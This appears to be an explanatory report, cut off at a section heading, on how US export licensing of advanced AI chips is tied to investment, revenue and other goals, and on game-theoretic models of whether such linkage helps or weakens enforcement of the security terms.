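# Linking Unrelated Policy Goals to Access to Frontier Compute

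## What is being linked, and how to tell whether it helps

Frontier compute means the advanced AI chips and data centers that developers need to train and run the most capable AI models. A government that controls access to it can attach conditions. Security conditions forbid the buyer to pass the chips to a barred party or rent them to one over a network, and require the buyer to protect the AI models on them from theft. Other conditions serve goals beyond security, such as investment, public revenue, farm exports, wages or energy supply. Economists call it linkage when the terms on one issue depend on what happens on another.

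Governments have long tied trade to matters such as human rights and intellectual property. Tying access to chips to other goals is newer, and most cases come from the United States in 2025 and 2026. Supporters expect buyers to keep their promises more reliably when they have more at stake. Opponents expect dilution, meaning that the licensing government weakens the security terms or their enforcement because it also wants something else from the buyer. Both effects could occur, even within one deal.

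### Why governments can control compute

Unlike data and algorithms, chips are hard to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make compute a suitable point of control. First, outsiders can detect large-scale AI work because it takes thousands of specialized chips, usually in big data centers that draw a great deal of power. Second, a supplier can refuse chips to one customer while selling them to another. Third, officials can count chips and measure their performance. Fourth, a handful of firms dominate the hardest steps of production. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

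Domestic authorities can also set terms for the data center itself, even when no chip crosses a border, because it needs land, building permits and a large grid connection.

The power to withhold a benefit matters most for linkage. *Issue linkage* (Currarini and Marchiori, 2022) describes the basic idea as joining an issue on which parties are tempted to free-ride to one whose benefits can be withheld from outsiders. Access to chips is one such benefit.

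This hold on buyers may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that better algorithms may cut the compute that dangerous AI requires, and that more countries may learn to make their own chips. Sastry and colleagues add that controls themselves give buyers a reason to evade them or to build a separate supply chain. Added goals increase that risk because each one makes buying chips legally more burdensome, and if the burden grows large enough, a buyer will turn to a rival supplier or a smuggler.

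### How a US chip license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules also apply to many chips made abroad with US technology. An exporter has to establish what the chip is, where it is going, who will own or use it, and what it will be used for.

The regulations sort goods by control number, and the most powerful AI chips fall under number 3A090. That classification depends largely on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the regulatory measure of its computing power. TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations that the chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 1,000 × 8, or 16,000. BIS can also measure a whole data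 center by adding up the TPP of its chips.

BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 contains close partners, for which many exports need no individual license. The D groups contain countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's guide to the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, lists the destinations for which advanced AI chips now need a license: countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

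However, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a license wherever it operates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as a Chinese customer, which is why a legal note on Mondaq (2026) urges exporters to trace ownership before they ship.

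A list of approved recipients can work in the buyer's favor. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS let UAE government agencies and certain named companies obtain advanced chips without a license, but kept the license requirement for every other recipient in the country. Approved recipients are still subject to the separate rules on forbidden end uses and end users.

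When an exporter does need a license, the review policy largely decides the outcome. Officials start from a refusal under a presumption of denial, but weigh each application under case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for direct exports to China and Macau. The class covers chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that a list of conditions is met.

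Most security terms guard against diversion or barred remote access. Diversion means passing chips to a user or place that the license does not allow, for instance when a front company in a permitted country buys servers and forwards them. With remote access, a customer elsewhere rents the chips over a network, so the chips never move. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the remote route in November. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will give companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. About 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000 TPP each would reach that figure. Sites that pool their work over a network count together, and an operator that takes on such customers after delivery also needs a license. BIS said in its press release,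 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule aims to keep data centers in third countries from becoming a way around limits on physical shipment.

Security terms can bind the host government as well as the buyer. When BIS opened a fast route for trusted foreign data centers in 2024, it required the host country to give assurances about the technology's safety (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

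The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a general scheme that required licenses for advanced chips and for the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced models, with a compliance date of May 15, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The law firm Jenner & Block expected, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, that new restrictions might both stop smuggling and give Washington leverage in trade talks. Without worldwide terms in force, the United States had more room to bargain country by country.

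### Three types of linkage

The economist Giovanni Maggi, in a 2016 survey, divided linkage into three types, which Vaaßen (2022), in *The scope of international agreements*, summarizes.

- Negotiation linkage is bargaining over two issues in one package. A Gulf government might settle its chip supply and its investments in the United States in the same talks.
- Enforcement linkage answers a breach on one issue with a penalty on another. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls.
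- Participation linkage uses benefits or penalties on one issue to get a party to join an agreement on another. Washington could, for example, offer easier chip licensing only to countries that join a pact on critical minerals.

A deal can have the first type of linkage without the second. Suppose a buyer promises a factory and receives chips, but the factory never opens. If the license continues anyway, the two issues were linked only in the negotiation. The main theoretical argument that linkage improves compliance is a repeated-game model in which the fear of losing two bargains deters more than the fear of losing one. That argument applies only where breaching one bargain puts the other at risk.

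The direction of the link also matters. The import threat uses trade to support chip security, while a threat to withhold chips over a missed investment target uses chip access to obtain investment. A government that uses its strongest penalty to enforce investment targets may be less able to deter chip diversion.

### How unrelated is "unrelated"?

Conditions vary in how closely they relate to security, and a rough measure is the number of steps between a condition and the security harm it should prevent. Some conditions in the January rule are one step away. The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must list remote users with ties to eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.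 An audit that counts the chips in a data center is just as direct. Removing any of these requirements would immediately make a specific kind of cheating easier.

Conditions at the other end have no evident tie to security, such as a share of sales revenue for the US Treasury, Chinese purchases of American crops, or wage rules for the workers who build a data center. Each may be good policy in its own right, but crop purchases, for example, do not help anyone find missing servers.

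Most of the arguments are about conditions that fall in between, and the January rule has some of these too. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert scarce factory capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. Requirements about corporate nationality also fall in between. Two Emirati AI companies on the approved list in the Federal Register must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their status. The November rule waives the new license requirement in the five diversion-risk countries for US-headquartered firms if exporters file reports. American regulators can reach a US parent more easily, but the waiver also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

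Officials tend to classify such conditions as security measures because they see security as keeping a lead over rivals. On this view, American technology stays ahead if American firms have the sales, factories and foreign partners to keep investing, so whatever strengthens the industry protects the country. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes the argument that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." In the UAE rule, BIS cited Emirati help against Iran, improved Emirati export controls and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, without separating the security reasons from the commercial ones. The security label also has legal effects, since BIS exempted the January rule from a presidential order on deregulation by stating that the rule's main direct benefit was national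 security.

Critics can accept all of this and still classify the conditions differently, because they judge them more narrowly, by who ends up using the chips. An investment pledge does not stop a data center manager from renting servers to a barred customer. It helps security only if the money arrives, would not have come anyway, builds capacity that matters, and widens the American lead by more than the exported chips narrow it. Any of those steps can fail. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that earlier administrations resisted Abu Dhabi's lobbying because they feared for closely guarded technologies such as those in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a fear that investment promises alone do not address.

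The critics have the stronger argument about classification. If any gain to American industry counts as security, almost every condition is related to security, and the term "unrelated" is no longer useful for telling conditions apart. But an indirect link to security can still be real, and some links are more direct than others. The limit on shipments to China affects relative computing power, so it is tied to security much more directly than a general pledge to invest.

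One measure can also mix several goals. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, imposed alongside the January rule. The duty exempts imports that help build up the US technology supply chain. The duty raises revenue, while the exemption serves industrial policy, so it makes sense to classify each condition separately, even within a single deal.

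### Four questions for each case

Classifying a condition does not show what effect it will have. A revenue share might leave the security terms unchanged, while a plausible supply-chain condition might displace them. Four questions help assess the effect.

**Did the added goal delay or speed access?** More issues usually mean slower talks. *Issue linkage*, a report from a European University Institute project, notes that the costs of negotiating grow with the number of parties and issues. Vaaßen cites an example from the economist Henrik Horn and the legal scholar Petros Mavroidis, in which merging two agreements with four possible combinations of strategies each produces one agreement with sixteen. But an official who wants the investment has a reason to speed up the license. The evidence is how the dates of announcement, application, license and delivery compare with those of similar buyers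 who faced only security terms. The security review may have caused a long gap, so records of what the two sides were still disputing would help identify the cause.

**Did it change the security terms?** The first step is to compare the rule or license before and after the deal, including exemptions. The comparison has to cover the whole package. For example, the UAE's move from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5 loosened many controls at once, but BIS kept the chip license requirement for companies not on the approved list. Timing can suggest that a concession was made in exchange for an added goal. Drafts, testimony from negotiators, or a comparable country that got the same terms without accepting the added goal would be stronger evidence, for or against. Unpublished side terms are a persistent problem because a comparison of public documents misses them.

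**Did it make the licensing government less willing to suspend access?** A government that earns money or investment from a buyer loses some of it when it cuts the buyer off. The best evidence is how the government responds to a known violation. In the November rule, BIS listed penalties it could use against countries that tolerate evasion, from new license requirements to a lower country group, as well as export bans on the foreign firms involved. If BIS penalized countries with small side deals but spared those with large ones for similar conduct, that would suggest the deals had weakened enforcement. A record with no suspensions is hard to interpret because the buyer may have complied, nobody may have checked, or officials may have found violations and did not act. We need the number of inspections and their findings to distinguish these cases.

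**Did the recipient comply more?** Compliance here means meeting the security terms, since a buyer can build every promised factory while its chips are diverted to others. Useful evidence includes unannounced counts of installed chips, audits of remote customers, and smuggling prosecutions. These can be compared before and after the deal, and with similar recipients whose deals lacked the added goal. The comparisons can mislead, however. Recipients that accept demanding conditions may have been more reliable from the start, which would make linkage look more effective than it is. A deal that brings in more inspectors will also turn up more violations, even if the buyer is complying better than before.

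## When joining two issues makes agreements easier to enforce

The early formal argument for linkage explains why governments sign agreements but not why they keep them. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) noted that most well-publicized linkage proposals came from governments trying to extend their dominance on one issue to others. They added a rationale based on mutual interest. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they treated concessions like goods that two countries can trade, with each giving way on the issue it values less.

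Suppose a chip supplier wants surprise audits of a buyer's data centers, and the buyer wants a larger quota of chips. The supplier would gain 5 from the audits and the buyer would lose 3. The buyer would gain 6 from the larger quota and the supplier would lose 2. Each proposal fails alone because one side would lose by it, but the two together leave each side 3 better off.

Adding issues does not always help. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) used international cases to classify what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. An added issue may create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. It may also shrink or eliminate that zone, or simply give the stronger party a gain. If the supplier in the example also insists on a factory that costs the buyer 5 and is worth 2 to the supplier, the buyer ends up 2 worse off than with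 no deal and rejects the whole package, including the audits.

A chip deal can fit both of Tollison and Willett's descriptions. The US government can use American firms' lead in chip design to obtain investment or crop purchases that a buyer would otherwise refuse. The buyer may still gain overall if it values the chips enough. But exchange alone gives the buyer no reason to keep its promises after the chips arrive.

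### The repeated game

No court can force a government to honor such a bargain, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Economists usually model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses in every period whether to cooperate or cheat. Both do better when both cooperate than when both cheat, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Both therefore cheat if they play only once, but if they expect to play again, the prospect of losing future cooperation can outweigh the gain from cheating today.

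The discount factor is the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives one period from now. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, calculates it by multiplying ordinary patience by the probability that the relationship lasts another period. A buyer that values next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's and sees an 84 percent chance that the deal survives the year has a discount factor of about 0.8.

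With a discount factor of 0.8, a benefit of 1 in every future period is worth 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 today. A buyer that cheats gains once, but it loses all future cooperation, which is worth four times the value of one period's cooperation. The table applies this to a buyer with a security bargain and an economic bargain. In the security bargain, cooperation is worth 2 a period and cheating gains 12 once. In the economic bargain, cooperation is worth 5 a period and cheating gains 6 once.

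| Bargain | Future loss after cheating | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alone | 2 × 4 = 8 | 12 | Fails |
| Economic alone | 5 × 4 = 20 | 6 | Holds, with 14 to spare |
| Both joined | 8 + 20 = 28 | 12 + 6 = 18 | Holds, with 10 to spare |
| Both joined, economic value cut to 2 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 12 + 6 = 18 | Fails |
| Both joined, economic value 5, extra gain of 12 from cheating on both at once | 8 + 20 = 28 | 12 + 6 + 12 = 30 | Fails |

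The economic bargain has 14 to spare in slack enforcement power, which Spagnolo (2001) defines in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* as the expected loss from punishment minus the expected gain from cheating. The security bargain falls 4 short. If the two are joined, breaking either promise ends cooperation on both, so the economic slack covers the security shortfall.

The gain from cheating on the joined bargain must include both issues, because a buyer that expects to lose everything has no reason to honor half of the deal. Spagnolo takes this step from the economists Bernheim and Whinston, who in 1990 modeled firms that collude in several markets at once.

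In the fourth row, economic cooperation is worth only 2 a period. The economic agreement would hold alone, since the buyer would lose 8 by breaking it and gain only 6. But that leaves slack of 2, which cannot cover the shortfall of 4 on the other issue. Under the joint penalty, the buyer breaks both promises, and the supplier loses an economic agreement that it could have kept. Spagnolo warns that where parties can only cooperate fully or not at all, a badly designed linkage may reduce the number of issues on which they cooperate.

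Spagnolo therefore states the general benefit in terms of patience, saying that linkage never raises, and often lowers, the discount factor that parties need to cooperate on all the issues at once. In the example, the security bargain alone requires a discount factor of about 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the package in the third row and 0.82 for the weaker package in the fourth. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.8 falls just short of what the fourth-row package requires.

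The two countries can also have slack on different issues. Suppose one gains a lot from cooperation on arms and the other from cooperation on trade, and each would cheat on the issue that matters less to it. Separate agreements would both fail, but a joint one can hold. This applies the exchange argument to enforcement. Spagnolo adds in a note that regular cash payments, where governments can make them, would correct such an imbalance more efficiently.

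Governments sometimes punish a violation on one issue by retaliating on another. The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows a member to withdraw trade concessions over violations of intellectual property rules, and to suspend intellectual property obligations over trade violations. Limão cites Ecuador, which won authorization to ignore its intellectual property obligations toward the European Union in retaliation for the EU's banana policy. WTO rules discourage such cross-retaliation in most other cases. In Spagnolo's model, those restrictions can only reduce welfare, but the model leaves out the transaction costs of linking issues.

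### Moving enforcement power and creating it

So far, except in the last row, the example has added up the two issues as if neither affected the other. Spagnolo calls such issues separable. Linking them uses slack from one issue on another without creating new enforcement power. This is enough to make a single "grand" agreement covering all the cooperative issues at least as good as any set of smaller ones.

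Two issues can also interact when a government's success on one changes how much it values further gains on the other. Spagnolo calls the issues substitutes if success on one lowers that value, and complements if it raises it.

Chips that a buyer owns and computing time that it rents from American cloud firms could be substitutes in this sense. A buyer that has cheated its way to extra chips has less use for extra cloud time, so it gains less from cheating on both than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. Losing both at once also hurts more than the sum of losing each alone, because the buyer has nothing to fall back on. Linking substitutes therefore increases total enforcement power as well as moving it between the issues.

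Complements make cheating on both more attractive. A buyer that diverts chips and also holds back a promised investment could spend the money on a secret data center to house them. The extra gain of 12 in the last row of the table stands for an interaction of this kind. (Spagnolo's complements also make the joint penalty somewhat milder, which the example ignores.)

Linking two complements adds no risk if both agreements already hold separately. Spagnolo's earlier version, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, said in its abstract that complements have the opposite effect to substitutes. The 2001 revision qualifies this, because a buyer can break two separate agreements on the same day. For example, two bargains might each be worth 3 a period, with a gain of 10 from cheating on either. Each looks safe alone, because the buyer would lose 12 to gain 10. But if cheating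 on both brings an extra 6, the buyer would lose 24 and gain 26, so it breaks both whether or not they are linked. In the last row of the table, the security bargain never held, so linking it puts a sound economic bargain at risk.

Spagnolo finds one exception, when a government gives each issue to a separate independent agency and the agencies cannot coordinate their cheating. Each agency then compares 12 with 10, and both bargains hold. Linkage that requires one central negotiator for both issues removes that protection and can harm cooperation. Where feasible, the best arrangement lets separate agencies decide whether to comply but ends cooperation on both issues if either agency breaches.

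Limão asks more narrowly whether linkage improves cooperation on both issues or helps one at the other's expense. In the model, two identical countries trade two goods whose production causes pollution that can cross the border. Without cooperation, governments set tariffs too high and pollution taxes too low. They can cooperate partially, unlike the all-or-nothing buyer in the table.

Limão finds that when policies are independent, linkage can only reallocate enforcement. Suppose countries can barely sustain free trade but cannot sustain high enough pollution taxes. A very small tariff hardly reduces their welfare, since they start from the best possible level, but it weakens the temptation to break the trade agreement. They can use the resulting slack to support higher pollution taxes. Total welfare rises, but people who buy imports pay more. If the pollution taxes were easier to enforce,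 the countries would instead lower those taxes and use the slack to support lower tariffs. Limão also cites a 1992 experiment by Phillips and Mason, in which linking two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

Limão uses "creating enforcement power" to mean making more cooperation feasible on both issues at once. Linking the issues does this only if the policies are strategic complements, meaning that a higher tariff increases the benefit of a higher pollution tax. A country that cheats on both raises its tariff and lowers its pollution tax. The higher tariff makes the lower tax less attractive, so the country gains less from cheating on both than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone.

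Spagnolo finds that linkage makes agreements easier to enforce when the issues are substitutes, and Limão finds that it does so when they are complements. These results are consistent because the two define the terms differently. Spagnolo's terms describe how a government values the payoffs from two issues, while Limão's describe how the level of one policy affects the benefit of changing another. In both models, linkage adds enforcement power when a government would gain less from cheating on both issues at once than the sum of its gains from cheating on each, or when it would suffer more from losing cooperation on both than the sum of its losses from each.

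Limão's conditions for this are demanding. The pollution has to cross borders, governments have to care enough about it, and the lobbies for industries that compete with imports cannot be too powerful. A country that gives pollution little weight will probably gain no new enforcement power from linkage.

Limão's example of independent policies is car tariffs and whaling rules. Crop purchases and data center audits look similarly independent. If they are, joining them can shift enforcement power from one to the other but cannot create more. The security terms then gain only if the economic terms have enforcement power to spare, and may lose some if they were the easier ones to enforce. An energy rule for data centers is a better candidate for creating enforcement power, because electricity affects how much the chips are worth to the buyer. But an interaction can also work against compliance,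 and its direction can't be inferred just from two conditions applying to the same building.

### Several players, and the decision to link

Chip agreements often involve a supplier government, a host government and many companies. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann, 1997) extends the repeated game to such settings. Lohmann considers both punishments that cross from one issue to another and player linkage, in which third parties help enforce a bargain. The two can be combined across domestic and international politics, so that a broken promise at home ends cooperation abroad, or the reverse. If the incentive to cooperate is stronger at one level, its "credibility surplus" can make up for a deficit at the other.

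The US rule of November 2026 on remote access has a similar structure. A data center operator that plans to close in two years may care little about future licenses, while its government may care a lot about the whole country's access. BIS threatens to move countries that tolerate evasion to a lower country group, which gives the host government a reason to police the operator. The threat also exposes honest buyers to a penalty for someone else's conduct. Lohmann finds conditions under which governments do better to keep domestic and international issues separate. The fourth row of the table suggests one reason, which is that when the surplus on one issue is too small to cover the deficit on the other, linking them can eliminate the surplus too.

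Even if linkage would help, the parties may not choose it. Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* models this choice as a three-stage game. Countries first vote on whether to link two negotiations, then decide which agreements to sign, and finally set their policies. One agreement provides a public good, such as lower emissions, that outsiders can enjoy without joining. The other provides benefits, such as shared research, that members can largely withhold from outsiders. In the model, a linked agreement attracts more members than the public-good agreement would alone, but usually fewer than the agreement with excludable benefits would alone, and never more.

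Imagine ten countries. If the issues were negotiated separately, three would sign a pact against chip diversion and all ten would join a club for chip access. Seven would sign a combined agreement. A country outside the three-member pact gains 4 from the others' efforts, while a member of a seven-member pact gains 6. Each member's benefit from the chip club falls from 9 to 8 when the club shrinks from ten members to seven. Linking the issues therefore adds 2 and takes away 1. In the usual case of the model, where countries outside the linked agreement do better than its members, all ten vote for linking. If each member instead lost 3 from the smaller club, they would vote against it.

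Carraro and Marchiori's model requires a unanimous vote, which fits a treaty among equals better than a US license. Washington can add a goal to a license without the buyer's vote, and the buyer can only accept, refuse or look elsewhere. The model's measure of excludability still applies. If other suppliers can provide chips of similar quality, countries lose less by being excluded from the American club, and linkage brings in fewer of them. A coalition of chip-producing countries would come closer to the model, since each would have to agree to tie its own exports to the common terms.

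### How well compute deals fit the models

Spagnolo and Limão both assume that each side sees what the other has done. Limão specifies that governments observe each other's actions at the end of every period. Some terms of a compute deal meet this assumption better than others. Anyone can see whether a promised factory has opened, and customs records show whether crop purchases have taken place. It is much harder to see who is using a data center through a chain of resellers, or whether a server that an auditor counted last spring is still there.

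This changes which kind of cheating benefits the buyer most. The buyer no longer has to break both promises. It can build the factory on schedule, keep the economic benefits and secretly divert chips. In the joined bargain from the third row of the table, diversion alone gains the buyer 12 and risks the full future loss of 28. If the supplier is certain to discover this, the buyer complies. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 8.4, so the buyer diverts. The security promise holds only if the chance of discovery is at least 12/28, or about 43 percent.

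Linkage therefore makes inspections more useful but cannot replace them. In the security bargain alone, even certain discovery would not deter the buyer, who would lose only 8 if caught. With the economic bargain added, moderately reliable inspections are enough to deter cheating. Negotiators who accept a large investment pledge instead of inspections would give up what makes the larger penalty effective.

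The punishing side must also impose the penalty when it discovers a breach. Limão concedes in a note that it may not carry out a threat to end all cooperation, since it would lose too. In the example, if the supplier discovers 60 percent of breaches and imposes the full penalty in 60 percent of those cases, the buyer faces a 36 percent chance of losing 28. Its expected loss is about 10, less than the 12 it gains by diverting the chips.

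Many real penalties are partial, such as a fine or a smaller quota. *Structure of International Cooperation in Trade, Investment and Environment* (Onder 2010) examines agreements on tariffs and taxes when both goods and capital move across borders. Separate and linked agreements provide the same level of enforcement if the issues are independent and the countries are alike. If the issues or countries differ, linkage can help by shifting spare enforcement power from one issue to the other. But linkage reduces enforcement if the rules limit punishment and the policies are strategic substitutes. A government that wants a joint penalty should therefore check that its agreement allows one. A clause that punishes chip diversion only with a proportionate cut in chip deliveries leaves the economic agreement's spare enforcement power unused.

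In the models, the joined bargain also holds only if the buyer places enough value on future benefits. Compute deals can in principle meet this condition, because chips become outdated and a buyer that plans to keep up will want licenses for years. But rules change quickly, as the short life of the AI Diffusion Rule showed. If the buyer values next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's, as assumed earlier, it must expect at least a 76 percent chance each year that the joined bargain will survive. Below that, its effective discount factor drops under 0.72 and it does better by cheating. A buyer that expects to have its own chip supply soon has the same incentive to cheat.

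Spagnolo also assumes that both sides know each other's gains and losses, but a supplier rarely knows how strongly a foreign government will feel domestic pressure to break its word. In Onder's first essay, on trade agreements, a government that cannot tell whether its partner is reliable starts with a small agreement and widens it as the partner cooperates. Licensing chips in installments would similarly limit the supplier's losses if it has misjudged the buyer. But good behavior on small shipments is weak evidence that the buyer is reliable. In Onder's model, an unreliable partner may wait one more period before cheating because it can gain more by cheating on the larger agreement that follows.

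Finally, the economic bargain must give the buyer a benefit that the supplier can take away. Negotiators can easily miss this because they count what an added goal brings to their own side. Lower tariffs on the buyer's exports would qualify if Washington could restore the old rates after a breach. A factory that the buyer owns in the United States might qualify if its future profits depended on good relations. A payment the buyer has already made does not qualify, because the money is gone whether or not the buyer cheats. A charge on each chip makes the agreement harder to enforce, because it leaves the buyer with less to lose by cheating. If the charge costs the buyer 3 a period, the value of economic cooperation falls from 5 to 2, and the joined bargain goes from the third row of the table, where it holds, to the fourth, where it fails.

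## How added goals can weaken the main one

The repeated-game models are mainly about whether the buyer has enough to lose. An added goal also changes what the licensing government has to lose, which applicants it accepts and how long it negotiates. Economists and political scientists have described at least five ways an added goal could weaken the security terms. Most of their work is about other fields, such as trade, schooling and monetary policy, so applying it to chips takes some inference.

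### Losing the will to punish

Suppose a buyer has diverted chips. Suspending its license would restore deterrence worth 5 to the licensing government and cost 3 in lost chip sales, so the government suspends it. Now suppose the buyer has also promised investment worth 4, which it would cancel if it lost the license. Suspension would then cost 7 and still bring only 5, so the government leaves the breach unpunished, and a buyer that foresees this has no reason to comply.

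In this example, any pledge worth more than 2 prevents suspension. A buyer that plans to divert chips could therefore offer a pledge as insurance. Investment due in yearly installments protects the buyer best, because the government would lose all the remaining installments if it suspended access. A finished factory gives the government no reason to avoid suspension if the factory would keep running anyway.

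If the threat of ending an economic bargain is stronger than needed to enforce its own terms, it can also help enforce the security terms, but only if the supplier is willing to end the bargain. The most useful added goals would be those whose loss would hurt the buyer a lot and the supplier little, which rules out a project that both governments badly want.

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy for a government to announce differs from the one it later prefers to carry out. *The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011) reviews the best-known case, in which a central bank promises low inflation and is then tempted to break its promise. The public expects this, and everyone ends up worse off. If the bank and the public deal with each other repeatedly, the bank's fear of losing its reputation can outweigh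 the temptation.

Reputation could also make suspension worthwhile for the chip supplier. If suspending one buyer also deterred a second from breaching, and that was worth another 3, the supplier would gain 8 and lose 7. But the second buyer has to learn about both the breach and the penalty, and it won't if the governments settle the matter quietly.

Another remedy is to give the decision to an agency that has no stake in the investment. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, notes that governments rarely delegate international economic policy in this way. Delegation works only if governments can commit to it, and they have a reason to take back control once a case becomes expensive.

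A timber dispute offers a parallel. The US trade agreement with Peru, in force since 2009, lets a US committee ask Peru to audit particular shipments for illegal logging. Political scientist Boram Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* describes how long US trade officials took to use this power. When campaigners asked for a formal review in 2009, officials gave Peru more technical assistance. In 2012 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a conservation group, compared export permits with Peruvian inspection reports. In a third of the cases it checked, timber shipped to the United States came from sites where inspectors had found no legal logging. Officials still declined to request audits, saying Peru had made significant progress. They made their first verification request in 2016.

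Lee takes the delay as a sign that governments may put diplomatic or economic interests ahead of enforcement, which fits the suspension example. But we do not know whether officials would have moved faster with less trade at stake, and without the trade agreement they would not have had this right to request an audit.

### Letting investment make up for weak security

Added goals can also dilute the security goal before any breach, when officials decide who gets a license. Suppose an applicant needs an average score of 70 out of 100, and security and investment count equally. An applicant with 50 on security and 90 on investment passes. No official has to relax a security rule, because the formula lets applicants make up for each missing point on security with a point on investment. A 2026 draft US rule raises a similar concern because it offered investment or security guarantees as ways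 to qualify.

Giving security more weight reduces the problem without removing it. If security counts for 80 percent, the applicant with 50 on security and 90 on investment scores 58 and fails, but an applicant with full marks on investment still passes with only 62.5 on security. If officials instead set a fixed minimum of 70 on security and check it before anything else, an applicant who scores 69 fails regardless of investment.

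That strictness is also the main objection to a minimum. The Dutch economist Henri Theil argued that policymakers should weigh their goals against each other instead of fixing target values in advance. Acocella and colleagues explain that this avoids the losses that come from choosing the wrong targets. With a minimum of 70, an applicant who scores 69 is rejected, even though they may pose hardly more risk than one who scores 70 and bring far more investment. A minimum also gives applicants no reason to exceed it.

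Theil's argument is strongest when officials know how much risk each point of security removes and how much investment would compensate for losing it. The economist Jan Tinbergen (1998), in *Problems of planning economic policy*, agreed that governments have to weigh their aims against each other. But he observed that they often know too little to find the best combination, and settle for fixed targets such as full employment or stable prices. Officials who license chips know even less about the harm a diverted shipment might do, so a minimum security score seems safer. They could still use investment to rank the applicants that meet it, but officials who want the investment would then be under pressure to score doubtful applicants generously on security.

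### Moving effort to what officials can count

Even an applicant that starts with good security may neglect it later. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them better than others. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a reward for each measured result. In money terms, the worker's payoff is

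fixed pay + expected rewards − cost of effort − risk premium.

The risk premium is half the worker's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the pay, so rewards based on noisy measurements are expensive to offer. The burden on the worker depends on total effort across all tasks, so raising the reward for one task draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it. A fixed wage may be best for the employer even when it can measure one of the tasks well.

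Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave students the answers to improve her performance rating.

A data center operator could face similar incentives. Suppose it has ten staff to split between construction and checks on remote customers. Officials can easily see whether a building is finished, but they see little of the customer checks. If license renewal depends partly on construction milestones, moving someone from customer checks to construction improves the operator's chances of renewal. Officials in the licensing government may respond the same way, since a signed investment is easier to report to a minister than a diversion that was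 prevented.

This argument holds only if the tasks compete for the same people and attention. A large company can hire more compliance staff, and a host government can assign construction to one ministry and inspections to another. The added goal then takes little away from security. The risk is greater for a small operator, or for an export control office already short of inspectors.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies include giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to another. They also treat restrictions as a substitute for rewards where performance is hard to judge. A salesperson on commission needs fewer rules against doing personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already directs effort toward sales. Applied to chips, this favors banning risky practices, such as renting through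 anonymous resellers, over rewarding an operator for careful screening that nobody can observe. It also supports a fixed security minimum.

### Longer talks and compulsory packages

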